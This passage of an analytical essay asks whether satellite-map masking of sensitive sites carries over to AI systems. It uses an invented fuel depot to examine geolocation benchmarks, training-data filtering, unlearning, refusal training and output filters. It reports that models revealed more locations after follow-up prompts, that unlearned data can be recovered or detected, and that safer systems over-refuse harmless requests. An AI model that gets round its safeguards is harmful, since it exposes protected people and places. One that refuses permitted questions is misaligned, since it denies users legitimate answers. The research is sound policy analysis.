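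Under the public terms, the government still decides which sites the institute masks. A critic might ask why Google Earth had to mask the golf course with the missile-defence battery in every picture back to 1985, even though the battery only arrived in 2017. There may be a good reason, such as the shape of the ground, or it may have been easier to apply one mask to all dates. The government does not have to explain its choice, because there is no procedure for objecting to a particular mask.

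The American limit on pictures of Israel shows how a restriction can include its own test. The law of 1997 did not ban sharp pictures outright. It forbade American companies to sell pictures more detailed than those already available from other commercial sources. Anyone could therefore check whether the limit was still justified by looking at what foreign companies sold. After the change from 2 metres per pixel to 0.4 in 2020, the same piece of ground could appear in

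(2 ÷ 0.4)² = 25

times as many pixels. Foreign companies had by then sold pictures sharper than two metres for years. A clear test helps critics make their case, but an agency still has to act on it.

### What outsiders can detect

People can notice some unannounced restrictions. Planet would not say how large an area its policy covered in April. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, BBC journalists worked out from what they could still open on Planet's website that the area seemed to include Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes how Copernicus users noticed that recent pictures of the Red Sea were missing. Sentinel-2 passes over the same place about every five days, so a missing picture is easy to spot. An expert guessed that the European authorities wanted to protect warships from the Houthis, the armed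 movement in Yemen.

Changes within a map are harder to find. In *MapWatch* (2016), Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues built a system that repeatedly collected Google Maps and Bing Maps tiles and compared the versions that users in different countries received. Paid online workers then picked out the differences that concerned national borders. The system found disputed borders that the companies drew differently for different users, and it detected one change while Google was still introducing it.

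This method works because the companies showed different maps to different people. If everyone sees the same mask, a watcher can only compare the tile with an older copy that someone saved. At level 8, where borders are easy to see, the world fits on 4⁸ = 65,536 tiles, which a program fetching 100 tiles per second could collect in 11 minutes. At level 19, where the buildings of a base are recognisable, there are 4¹⁹ tiles, or about 275 billion, and the same program would need 87 years.

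The program could check a thousand known bases in about an hour, at 400 tiles each. But it would miss masks on sites not on the list, which a watcher would most like to find. It would also flag every base whose picture the company had merely updated, so a person would have to look at each difference.

Someone who finds a masked site on a map cannot tell who asked for the masking, even by comparing tiles, because the finished picture looks the same whoever was responsible. Google told Herrman that its suppliers may have done the blurring on its map, so someone who finds a blurred base there does not know whether to complain to Google, the supplier or a government.

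### What checking a request would take

Anyone who wants to check a request first has to know who made it. In its email, Planet identified the requester only as "the U.S. government". CJR contacted eight government offices, including the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the agency that licenses satellites, and none of them commented. Vantor said that the government had not contacted it, although Planet had written that the request went to every company. Perhaps Planet was mistaken, or the government saw no need to ask Vantor, which was already restricting pictures under its own policy. If a particular office had signed the request, a reporter or a member of Congress could have asked that office which account was true.

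The requester also has to give a reason specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. "Protecting allied personnel" can justify hiding almost anything in a war. An expert can much more easily examine the claim that pictures less than two weeks old would show where air-defence batteries are, by asking how often the batteries move. That claim also implies how long the restriction needs to last.

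An expiry date makes requesters justify a restriction again if they want to extend it. Planet's restriction was to last until the conflict ended, and nobody could predict when that would be. Planet released the pictures of Iran in early July, and within days the fighting had started again. If the restriction had a fixed term of, say, 30 days, the government would have had to explain in early May why it still needed to hide pictures from March.

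Those who lose access need someone independent to appeal to. Under managed access, a journalist could ask Planet to release a picture in the public interest, but the decision was Planet's, and it may not have wanted to annoy an important customer. An expert on satellite imagery told the BBC that such companies sometimes agree to voluntary requests for commercial reasons. Outsiders also could not be sure of getting an explanation. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, reports in *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request* that it contacted Planet in May and received no answer.

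A judge or a panel with security clearance could hear such appeals. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside the government, but a company cannot easily test a claim that rests on secret intelligence. The judge or panel could see both the intelligence and the picture, and could order a partial release, for example of a bombed school but not of a nearby air-defence battery.

Finally, companies could publish how many requests they receive, from whom, and how many they grant. Totals would show whether requests are rare or routine without revealing the hidden sites. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs a humanitarian research laboratory at Yale, told CJR that the limits of 2026 were business as usual, except that the public knew about them. Planet and the predecessor of Vantor had limited pictures of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies it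 did not name. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that speaks openly about requests, as Planet did in April, attracts criticism that a more discreet competitor avoids.

These safeguards take time, and a government may need a picture hidden the same day. It could get a short delay by asking, but a longer one would require an independent decision. Planet's first delay, of 96 hours, might have given a panel enough time to meet, but investigators would still have lost the three days that Strick considers crucial.

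The fourth premise was not true of Planet's restrictions or of Bing's German masks, which an unnamed agency had requested. It came closest to true in the Sentinel case, where the United States had to persuade a body that did not depend on it for revenue and published its decision.

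## What an AI model can disclose without a stored picture

When Microsoft replaced the tiles that showed a German barracks, everyone who later opened Bing Maps got the replacements. This ended the disclosure on Bing, though other companies' pictures remained. The fifth premise of the argument from maps to AI is that an AI developer also has a stored item it can alter to end a disclosure. Whether this is true depends on how the AI system arrives at its answer.

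An AI system can recall a fact from its training, infer where someone took a photograph, retrieve a source, or combine facts that are harmless by themselves. Brackmoor, the invented fuel depot from the discussion of the American guidelines, can illustrate all four. Suppose the mapping agency has blurred its aerial photograph of the depot and deleted the valve and the guards' hours from the public file, and someone then asks an AI system about the place.

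### Recalling a fact from training

The local newspaper ran a dozen articles about a plan to enlarge Brackmoor, and a developer's training data included them. The resulting model might mention the plan, the number of tanks and the road outside. Deleting the newspaper's articles and any copies the developer kept would not change the trained model, because the articles have already affected its weights. The developer holds the weights too, but they contain no entry for Brackmoor that it could edit. If the developer has released the model for download, thousands of other people may also have the weights.

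Researchers have nevertheless found something like a map inside such models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They recorded the numbers that the model calculated internally as it read each name. They then fitted a "linear probe", a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed factor and adds up the results:

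latitude ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ.

Here the *a*'s are the model's internal numbers and the *c*'s are the factors. A second set of factors gives the longitude. The researchers fitted the probe on some of the places and tested it on the others. They scored its predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With the largest Llama-2 model, the probe scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States, and only 0.36 for places within New York City.

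A high score does not prove that the model contains a map, because the probe could learn the positions of the countries by itself if the model recorded only which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted new probes with whole countries left out. The predictions for the missing countries were worse but still much better than chance. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the predictions were only a little better than chance.

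Llama-2 is now an old model, but later work helps to explain the result. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other in text. They assume that for place names this depends on distance:

P(*i* and *j* together) = P(*i*) × P(*j*) × C(distance between *i* and *j*).

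P(*i*) is how often the name *i* appears overall. If C is 5 at a distance of ten kilometres, any two towns ten kilometres apart appear together five times as often as they would by chance. The researchers proved that a simple model trained on such counts arranges the words in a pattern that reflects the distances, even if the text contains no coordinates. They found similar patterns in large language models.

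Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence that named two months together, and the months still formed a circle in the model's internal numbers. Many other words vary with the time of year, and these were enough to preserve the pattern. The experiment did not cover places, but the same thing could happen with them. A developer could delete every sentence that names both the Brackmoor depot and its town, and still leave sentences that link each of them to the same river, bus route and football club.

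However, a site's rough position reveals much less than its layout. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared their answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Two of the models did worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and the third did only slightly better. The scores partly measured whether a model wrote like an Airbnb host, and larger models probably contain more local detail. Still, a model is unlikely to have learned the location of a valve at an obscure depot unless its training data covered the depot in detail.

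The researchers then trained the models on some of the listings and tested them on areas left out of the training. The models did better on those areas when they received each location in a form that preserved distances rather than as written coordinates. Their descriptions were accurate enough to modestly improve another model that matches texts to places. Leaving a site out of the training data therefore does not prevent a model from inferring things about it from its surroundings. At Brackmoor, a model might infer that the land is flat and the road busy, but it could not infer where the valve is.

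### Inferring a location from a photograph

A driver stops near Brackmoor to photograph the sunset, with the tanks in the background, and posts the picture without saying where it is. Someone else uploads it to an AI system, which names the town. The driver and the website store the photograph, and the developer receives it only when somebody uploads it. A ministry could not have listed it in advance, because the driver may have taken it that morning. The system relied on general knowledge about roofs, road markings and plants, none of it specific to Brackmoor.

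Several recent tests have measured how well models can work out where a photograph was taken. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 photographs from California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and compared the models with 268 people who had little practice at the task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used 6,000 photographs from Flickr and gave the models no search or other tools. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models turn, zoom and move around in an offline copy of Google's street-level pictures. Forty-two of the starting points came from world championship finals in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is.

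| Test | Error of a leading model | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5: 4.4 km | People with little practice: 37 km |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview: 37 km | Top-division GeoGuessr players: 151 km |
| Mao and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8: 207 km | Better of two finalists: 70 km |

The first two rows give medians, and the third gives the distance that corresponds to the average game score. A street in a Californian city is easier to place than a road that could be anywhere in the world, so comparing the rows reveals little about which model is best. The human and model figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic took its human figure from an earlier GeoGuessr study, whose players saw different pictures and could look around. The finalists had only one minute per round but could mark their guess on a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

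In other tests, the models also did much better than ordinary people and nearly as well as the best players. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the best model its researchers tested was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a team that included the reigning GeoGuessr world champion. In *GeoAgent* (2026), leading models did better than six volunteers who were beginner or intermediate players.

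Models seldom find the exact spot. Claude Mythos Preview placed 24 per cent of the Flickr photographs within a kilometre of their true location. In California, GPT-5 came within 564 metres for 17 per cent of the pictures, compared with 6 per cent for the human participants. The best model in *ERGeoBench* (2026) identified the right city about half the time but the right street only about 5 per cent of the time.

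A large error can still be useful to someone searching for a depot. At ten seconds per square kilometre, the rate assumed earlier for scanning unblurred pictures, a country the size of Germany would take about 1,000 hours. A circle with a radius of 37 kilometres covers

π × 37² ≈ 4,300 square kilometres

and would take about 12 hours. With a radius of 4.4 kilometres, the search would take ten minutes. These are medians, so half the time the depot would lie outside the circle.

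Brackmoor might also be harder to place than the pictures in these tests. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models did very well on pictures like those on social media but struggled with less distinctive scenes. In Qian, Chen and colleagues' *Where on Earth?* (2025), models scored up to 42.7 per cent higher on pictures from mostly European and American videos than on pictures from Chinese ones. A model has less information for locating a plain road in a region that few people photograph.

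Some models often decline to answer. In the Californian test, GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78 per cent of the photographs, Claude Sonnet 4 for 23 per cent and GPT-4o for 13 per cent. The remaining responses were not all refusals, because some were answers in the wrong format. The lack of a usable address also does not show that a model was unable to give one. When Luo and colleagues changed the prompt, GPT-4o gave an address for about three quarters of the photographs it had previously left unanswered.

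Mao and colleagues found something similar, although they allowed "I do not know" as an answer and were not testing privacy. The 23 models declined to guess in 19 per cent of all championship rounds, even though any guess would have earned points. On another set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2's scores imply that it answered only 23 times. Its average score on those was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's on all 80. It may have answered only the easier ones, but it could clearly locate many pictures.

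A model's explanation of how it identified a place is a poor guide for a developer who wants to remove the knowledge that gave the place away. In the Georgia Tech test, the models gave vague reasons or none, and experts found that some of the details were invented. James Hays, one of the researchers, believes that the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and only then look for evidence to support the guess. If he is right, removing a model's knowledge of the clue it mentions might not change its answer.

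### Judging how much to reveal

A developer could train a model to judge from the picture itself how much to reveal, instead of relying on a list of sites. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models do this. For each of 1,200 photographs, people decided whether a model should withhold the location, give only the country or city, or give the exact place. They usually allowed an exact answer for a famous landmark but not for a political protest.

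The researchers then asked 14 models where the pictures were taken. The best model matched the human judgement in 49.7 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6 per cent of the pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for only 11.5 per cent, but it revealed too little for 39.2 per cent, which made it less useful to people with innocent questions. Follow-up questions made most models less careful. GPT-5 at first gave an exact place for 48 per cent of the photographs that people had not taken to show a location, and follow-up questions raised this to 92 per cent.

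The models judged better when they had guidelines and a choice of options. GPT-5 then picked the appropriate level 65 per cent of the time, while its free answers matched it only 45 per cent. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found a similar gap inside four smaller models. A linear probe of each model's internal numbers just before it answered identified the appropriate level 54 to 59 per cent of the time, but the answers matched it only 28 to 47 per cent of the time. These models evidently contain some information about what is appropriate that their answers do not reflect.

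Even a model with perfect judgement of this kind might not protect Brackmoor. The photographs Yang and colleagues used are sensitive because of the people in them, such as children, protesters and bystanders. The driver's picture shows a sunset and some tanks. To treat it as sensitive, the model would have to recognise that the tanks belong to a protected site, probably by working out the location and then checking it against a list.

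### Fetching a source

The town library scans a drawing of Brackmoor's pipes from an old planning application and puts it on its website. When someone asks an AI system about the depot, the system searches the web, finds the drawing and describes where the valve is.

Here the library holds a stored drawing. If the library takes it down, the system can no longer fetch it from there, although a search engine may keep a copy for a while. The developer can also stop its system from opening that page. Blocking the page is very close to what Microsoft did with its tiles, because the page has an address, as a tile does, and the block affects everyone who asks afterwards.

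The developer can also check the system's search queries before it sends them. In another of Anthropic's tests, models with web search had to work out where anonymous Twitter users lived. A monitoring program blocked any query that contained a user's pseudonym or a passage copied from a post. Anthropic did this to prevent cheating, but a developer could use a similar check to protect a site.

If the council's website has the drawing too, the requester has to get both copies removed, as with the valve that five websites showed.

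Retrieval seems to have added fairly little to what models could already do with photographs in 2025. Qian and colleagues tested 13 models and found that web search improved their scores on street-level locations by an average of 6.5 per cent. When the models only had to choose the right country, search sometimes lowered their scores, by 13.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Retrieval matters more for a document such as the drawing, because a model that has never encountered it can only guess where the valve is.

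According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Bellingcat ran 500 tests in June 2025, and Google Lens, which looks for similar pictures online, outperformed most of the language models. Removing a picture can help hide a place when identifying it depends on finding that picture, but a model that infers the place from general knowledge does not need one.

### Combining harmless facts

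An airport's annual report shows how much fuel the airport uses. A railway company announces that it has closed the freight line that used to bring the fuel. The council's minutes record complaints about extra tankers on the road from Brackmoor. An AI system reads all three and concludes that the airport now depends on Brackmoor alone. RAND made an exception for this kind of hidden weak point.

Three different organisations hold the three documents, none of which is sensitive. The sensitive conclusion did not exist in writing until the system produced it. A ministry could ask the airport, the railway and the council to hide ordinary facts that passengers and residents need, or it could ask the developer to block a conclusion that other documents might also support.

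American classification rules address this problem. Under a presidential order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, officials may classify a combination of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) repeats the rule for NASA and defines a compilation as a collection of existing unclassified items. If Brackmoor belonged to the American government, an official report linking the three documents could meet these conditions. A plain list of their titles would not, because it would reveal nothing new.

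Specialists disagree about how far officials should take the rule. Classifying a combination of items may seem pointless, because an adversary who can get the separate items can also combine them. A counterargument is that combining them takes skill and work, which the government need not do for its adversaries. The Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule because of the large volume of data it stores and sends.

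AI systems weaken that reply because they reduce the effort required. Anthropic argues that what protects many people and facilities is "not secrecy so much as cost". In one of its tests, the models had to match invented social media accounts belonging to the same person. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

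The test with Twitter users gives a rough idea of how well combination works on real material. The models had a week of posts from each of 1,697 people, taken from a collection published in 2010. For 135 of them, or 8 per cent, at least one model reliably came within a kilometre of the person's presumed home. Most of these people had mentioned a specific place, such as a street or a campus building. The models located only 17 people, or 1 per cent of the total, purely from clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams. The best model's median error was 20 kilometres. Combination therefore worked well for finding a person's city but rarely found their home, though Anthropic thinks its restrictions on the test limited the models' performance.

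A model can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with made-up names. The statements gave only each place's distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One of the places was Paris, but no statement identified it. The models learned to predict such distances with an average error of 283 kilometres and could state some of what they had inferred. Their predictions were worse for cities closer than 2,000 kilometres. A developer who searched this training data for "Paris" would not have found the statements that revealed it.

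In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that claimed to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, had compiled it from public sources. The Department of Energy argued that this made no difference, because American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone creates it. In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the magazine from publishing the article.

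The ban lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, on the same subject, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. By suing, the government had also suggested that Morland was on the right track.

The government in that case had a manuscript to suppress and a court with power over the publisher, but it could not stop others from working through the same sources. With an AI system, there is no manuscript to suppress in advance, and any user who asks the right question may get it to repeat the work.

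### When the answer is wrong

A model's answer can also be wrong. One photograph in Anthropic's test showed the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. Claude Mythos 5 placed it correctly. Claude Opus 5 chose Melbourne, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose Wellington because New Zealand has a more famous pub of that name. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* quotes a complaint that "you don't know when it's just making stuff up."

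Suppose the system mistakes the tanks in the driver's picture for those of a dairy 30 kilometres from Brackmoor. Someone who wants to attack a fuel depot might go to the dairy instead. The ministry would not have put the dairy on its list, and the dairy's owner would have had no reason to ask for protection. If a map labelled the dairy as a fuel depot, the owner could see the mistake and report it, but an AI system may make the mistake in a single conversation that the owner never sees.

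Wrong answers protect Brackmoor a little, because an attacker has to check each one. But they also make it harder to withhold the right answer. If the system refused only when about to name the correct place, a user could treat the refusal as confirmation. To avoid this, the developer would have to block wrong guesses about the depot as well, including the one about the dairy.

### What the map comparison gets right

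A defender of the comparison with maps can reply that AI systems get specific facts from sources. The position of Brackmoor's valve comes from a drawing, and a system that describes it correctly has almost certainly had access to that drawing or to something based on it. The poor results that Chu and colleagues got before they trained their models on local descriptions support this. If the library removes the drawing, AI systems can no longer fetch it there, and developers who later collect web pages will not find it there. The ministry can make one request to the library instead of asking every AI developer.

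This is a strong reply because it covers some of the information most useful to an attacker. Removing a document, like masking, works best for details of a site's layout that are hard to find elsewhere. For retrieval, the fifth premise is largely true if the requester can find the copies.

The reply does not help much with models that have already learned from the drawing. Their developers would need unlearning or filters, and a developer that has released its weights cannot recall every copy. The reply also does not cover the driver's photograph or the airport's dependence on the depot, because neither answer comes from a document about Brackmoor that someone could remove. In these cases the developer would have to control the system's answer each time someone asks.

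## Ways of withholding information from a model's answers

An AI developer stores training data, weights, filters and lists of web pages that affect its model's answers about Brackmoor. It can change any of these after a request, although it has no picture of Brackmoor to blur. Under the fifth premise, the change must end the disclosure.

Developers have five main methods of withholding information from a model's answers. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the model's training data. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The other three are refusal training, input and output filters, and retrieval blocking, which keeps the system from fetching chosen sources. The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, and they exclude the time needed to decide whether to grant a request.

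| Method | What the company changes | Time to follow a request | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking on a map | Stored tiles | Days to months | Restore the original picture |
| Data filtering | Training data for the next model | Months | Train again with the material included |
| Unlearning | Weights | Days to weeks | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |
| Refusal training | Weights | Days to weeks | Return to a saved copy, or train again |
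| Input and output filters | A program outside the model | Hours to days | Adjust the filter or switch it off |
| Retrieval blocking | A list of sources | Minutes to hours | Take the source off the list |

### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Filtering the training data is removal, while refusal training and filters on a deployed model are suppression. Most methods that researchers call unlearning are also suppression, despite the name.

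Masking is also suppression by this standard, because Microsoft must have kept the unblurred pictures to be able to redraw its masks. The blur worked on Bing because visitors could see a base only through the tiles, but information in a model can come out in many more ways. Someone can ask for a depot's address, its distance from the station or the best place to photograph it, and a developer that suppresses one of these answers may miss the others.

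Removing material from the training data can also fail to keep the information out of a model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed Disney artwork, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, if a developer removed every newspaper article about Brackmoor, the model might still learn the same facts from a railway enthusiast's blog.

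### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering out training data on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. To build the filter, they had another model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subject. The strictest version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the main training data. A milder version sent some of the suspicious documents to a classifier, a small program that sorts texts into categories, and kept those it labelled harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

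The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the public version of this test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the hardest version, where a model had to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their results in other subjects did not suffer. The filtered models also held up well against further training on some 300 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

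The filtering did not help when the question included the information. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A model that had never learned where Brackmoor's valve is could likewise explain a drawing a user uploaded. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find such a document, a person could usually find it without the model, so the model adds little.

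They also suggest that developers could use this weakness to manage access, by keeping sensitive material in a database and connecting it to the model only for trusted users. The fire brigade could then get the valve's location from a model that had never learned it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another technique that produces two versions of a model, one with the sensitive ability for trusted users and one without it.

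Information about a single site is harder to remove from training data than information about a field of science. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, could precisely exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, because biological databases record which organism each genome belongs to. Nobody labels web pages by the depot they describe. A search for "Brackmoor" would find the newspaper articles but miss a complaint about "the tanks on the ring road". If a village had the same name, the search would also return unrelated pages, such as its football club's results.

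In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while leaving biology intact. They removed either whole documents from the training data or only the medical tokens within them. With whole documents removed, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and with only tokens removed, it matched one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Removing tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects.

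Such a filter could cut one sentence about the depot from the council's minutes and leave the rest. But a model can still infer the depot's rough position from the surrounding roads and towns, whereas little else in the data can replace the enormous number of pages about medicine once they are removed. Neither experiment tested whether filtering can hide a single place. It would probably work better for the valve, because other texts seldom imply its position.

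Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one could, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a developer that left descriptions of all military sites out of the training data might later find it hard to teach the model to discuss one base and refuse to discuss another.

Data filtering is also slow. Suppose that a developer starts a new model every six months and needs four months to train and test it. A request that arrives at a random time waits three months on average for the next start, so the model without the material appears after seven months, and users get answers from the old model until then. Starting over for each request would be extremely expensive, and Bogen and colleagues suggest handling requests in batches. Seven months may be acceptable for a refinery's layout,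 but a mobile missile battery would have moved many times by then.

### Changing the weights after training

Unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result without starting over. For the unwanted text, the simplest unlearning methods run ordinary training in reverse, so that the actual next word becomes less probable. Meanwhile, they continue ordinary training on other text so that the model does not lose everything else. The program looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

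forgetting loss + λ × retention loss.

The forgetting loss is large while the model can still reproduce the unwanted material, and the retention loss is large when the model does badly on material it should keep. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses, and a small λ makes the model forget more thoroughly but lose more of its other knowledge.

A developer can apply this method to a single depot because the developer chooses which text the model should forget. The developer therefore needs a file of statements about Brackmoor, including the ones the ministry wants to hide.

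In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning removes information from a model. They invented 400 people, gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise them. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of these details. Such details should be easier to remove than facts about a depot, because one person's postcode reveals nothing about another's, whereas facts about a depot are connected to facts about its town. After one of the methods, the model usually answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers, who had full access to the model, could recover up to 97 per cent of the postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten.

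Ordinary users of a hosted system do not have that access, so in practice they may be unable to get the information. But a developer could not honestly tell a ministry that it had deleted the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most methods of this type on the lowest of three levels, where the model stops giving the answer but may still contain the knowledge. It describes true forgetting as an unsolved problem.

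Unlearning can also remove too much. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that a model represents different people, brands or medical terms with overlapping sets of numbers. Unlearning one can therefore damage what the model knows about another, even if the two seem unrelated. Li and colleagues found such damage in three areas of knowledge and two model families. The usual check misses this damage because the developer asks the model only about what it was meant to forget.

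Damage from unlearning can be harder to notice than a map company's mistake in blurring the wrong house, which the neighbours can see. If unlearning the Brackmoor depot made a model unreliable about some medicine, its answers might still be fluent, and nobody would think of the depot as the cause. Li and colleagues propose checking in advance what a request might damage and repairing the model afterwards. In their tests, this restored most of the lost knowledge. However, the developer has to decide beforehand which subjects to protect and can't list everything users might ask about.

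Unlearning can cause something like signalling by masking, even though a model has no visible grey patch where the depot used to be. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the outputs of models before and after unlearning. It detected unlearning with over 90 per cent accuracy, even from answers to questions unrelated to the removed material. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The signs were clearest in the models' internal numbers, which users of a hosted system cannot see. An outsider may not need the original model, since a classifier trained on one model's internal numbers also worked well on others.

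It does an attacker little good to know that a developer has removed something, which the developer may have announced anyway. Knowing what it removed is more useful. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 models and could identify the unlearned items with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose that a country has 2,000 fuel depots and a developer has made its model unlearn 20 of them. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time would flag about 20 of these and

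0.01 × 1,980 ≈ 20

of the others. The result would be a list of 40 depots, half of them sensitive, where there had been 2,000 candidates. Most tests would be less accurate than the best one, so a real list would contain more mistakes. Korda's search for blurred patches on Yandex worked in much the same way, though he could see the patches directly.

### Teaching a model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer collects requests that the model should decline and trains the model until it will probably refuse them. The developer also includes similar but harmless requests with normal answers, so that the model learns to distinguish the two.

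The developer could teach the model to decline questions that name Brackmoor. The model could still answer someone who sends a photograph of the tanks and asks only where it was taken. The developer could instead teach a general rule, such as declining to point out the weak points of fuel depots. Unlike a mask on a map, such a rule can protect a depot that no ministry has listed or that nobody has built yet.

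General rules are hard to apply well, as the tests with questions about where photographs were taken showed. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a test with 844 records of biological sequences, some for toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins but also 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of the harmless sequences, but it refused none of the toxins either.

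*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading systems in which safer systems tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the rankings for safety and for refusing harmless requests was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Few developers seem to have avoided this trade-off, though the correlation does not prove that they must accept it.

*Blind Refusal* is about a different problem: models enforcing rules regardless of whether the rule is fair or the authority behind it legitimate. A model trained to decline questions about damage at military sites might refuse to answer a reporter who asks whether a missile hit the school next door. A developer that teaches a general rule cannot know in advance all the questions it will affect, whereas a map company knows which requests it has granted.

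Refusal training can work better when combined with data filtering. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on data without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on data from which entire medical documents had been removed did poorly because it also refused many ordinary questions.

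A related kind of training, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted subjects. In the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, it kept models from answering even when they were given the relevant summary. Combining it with data filtering protected better than either method alone, but no combination withstood every test.

### Checking questions and answers

Filters can withhold information without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters. One checks the user's question, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. The developer writes rules for which kinds of content are forbidden and allowed, then uses a model to generate many training examples from them. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and retrains the filters. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*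 (2026), judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It runs a check that takes little compute on everything, and a more compute-intensive one only on content that the first has flagged.

Developers can adjust filters after release. In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Montti (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had returned with a new filter that might stop harmless requests. In August, Anthropic said an update had led to 85 per cent fewer biology questions being diverted to a weaker model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

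To block answers about a particular depot, a filter has to recognise it. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a company often has to keep the information it wants to suppress. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could find and remove copies. An AI developer would similarly need a list of sensitive sites. It would also need details of each site to catch answers that describe the site without naming it. Anyone who stole this list would have the information in a much more convenient form than the model's answers had ever provided. A filter that blocks a whole category of sites doesn't need the list, but it also blocks answers about sites that nobody asked to protect.

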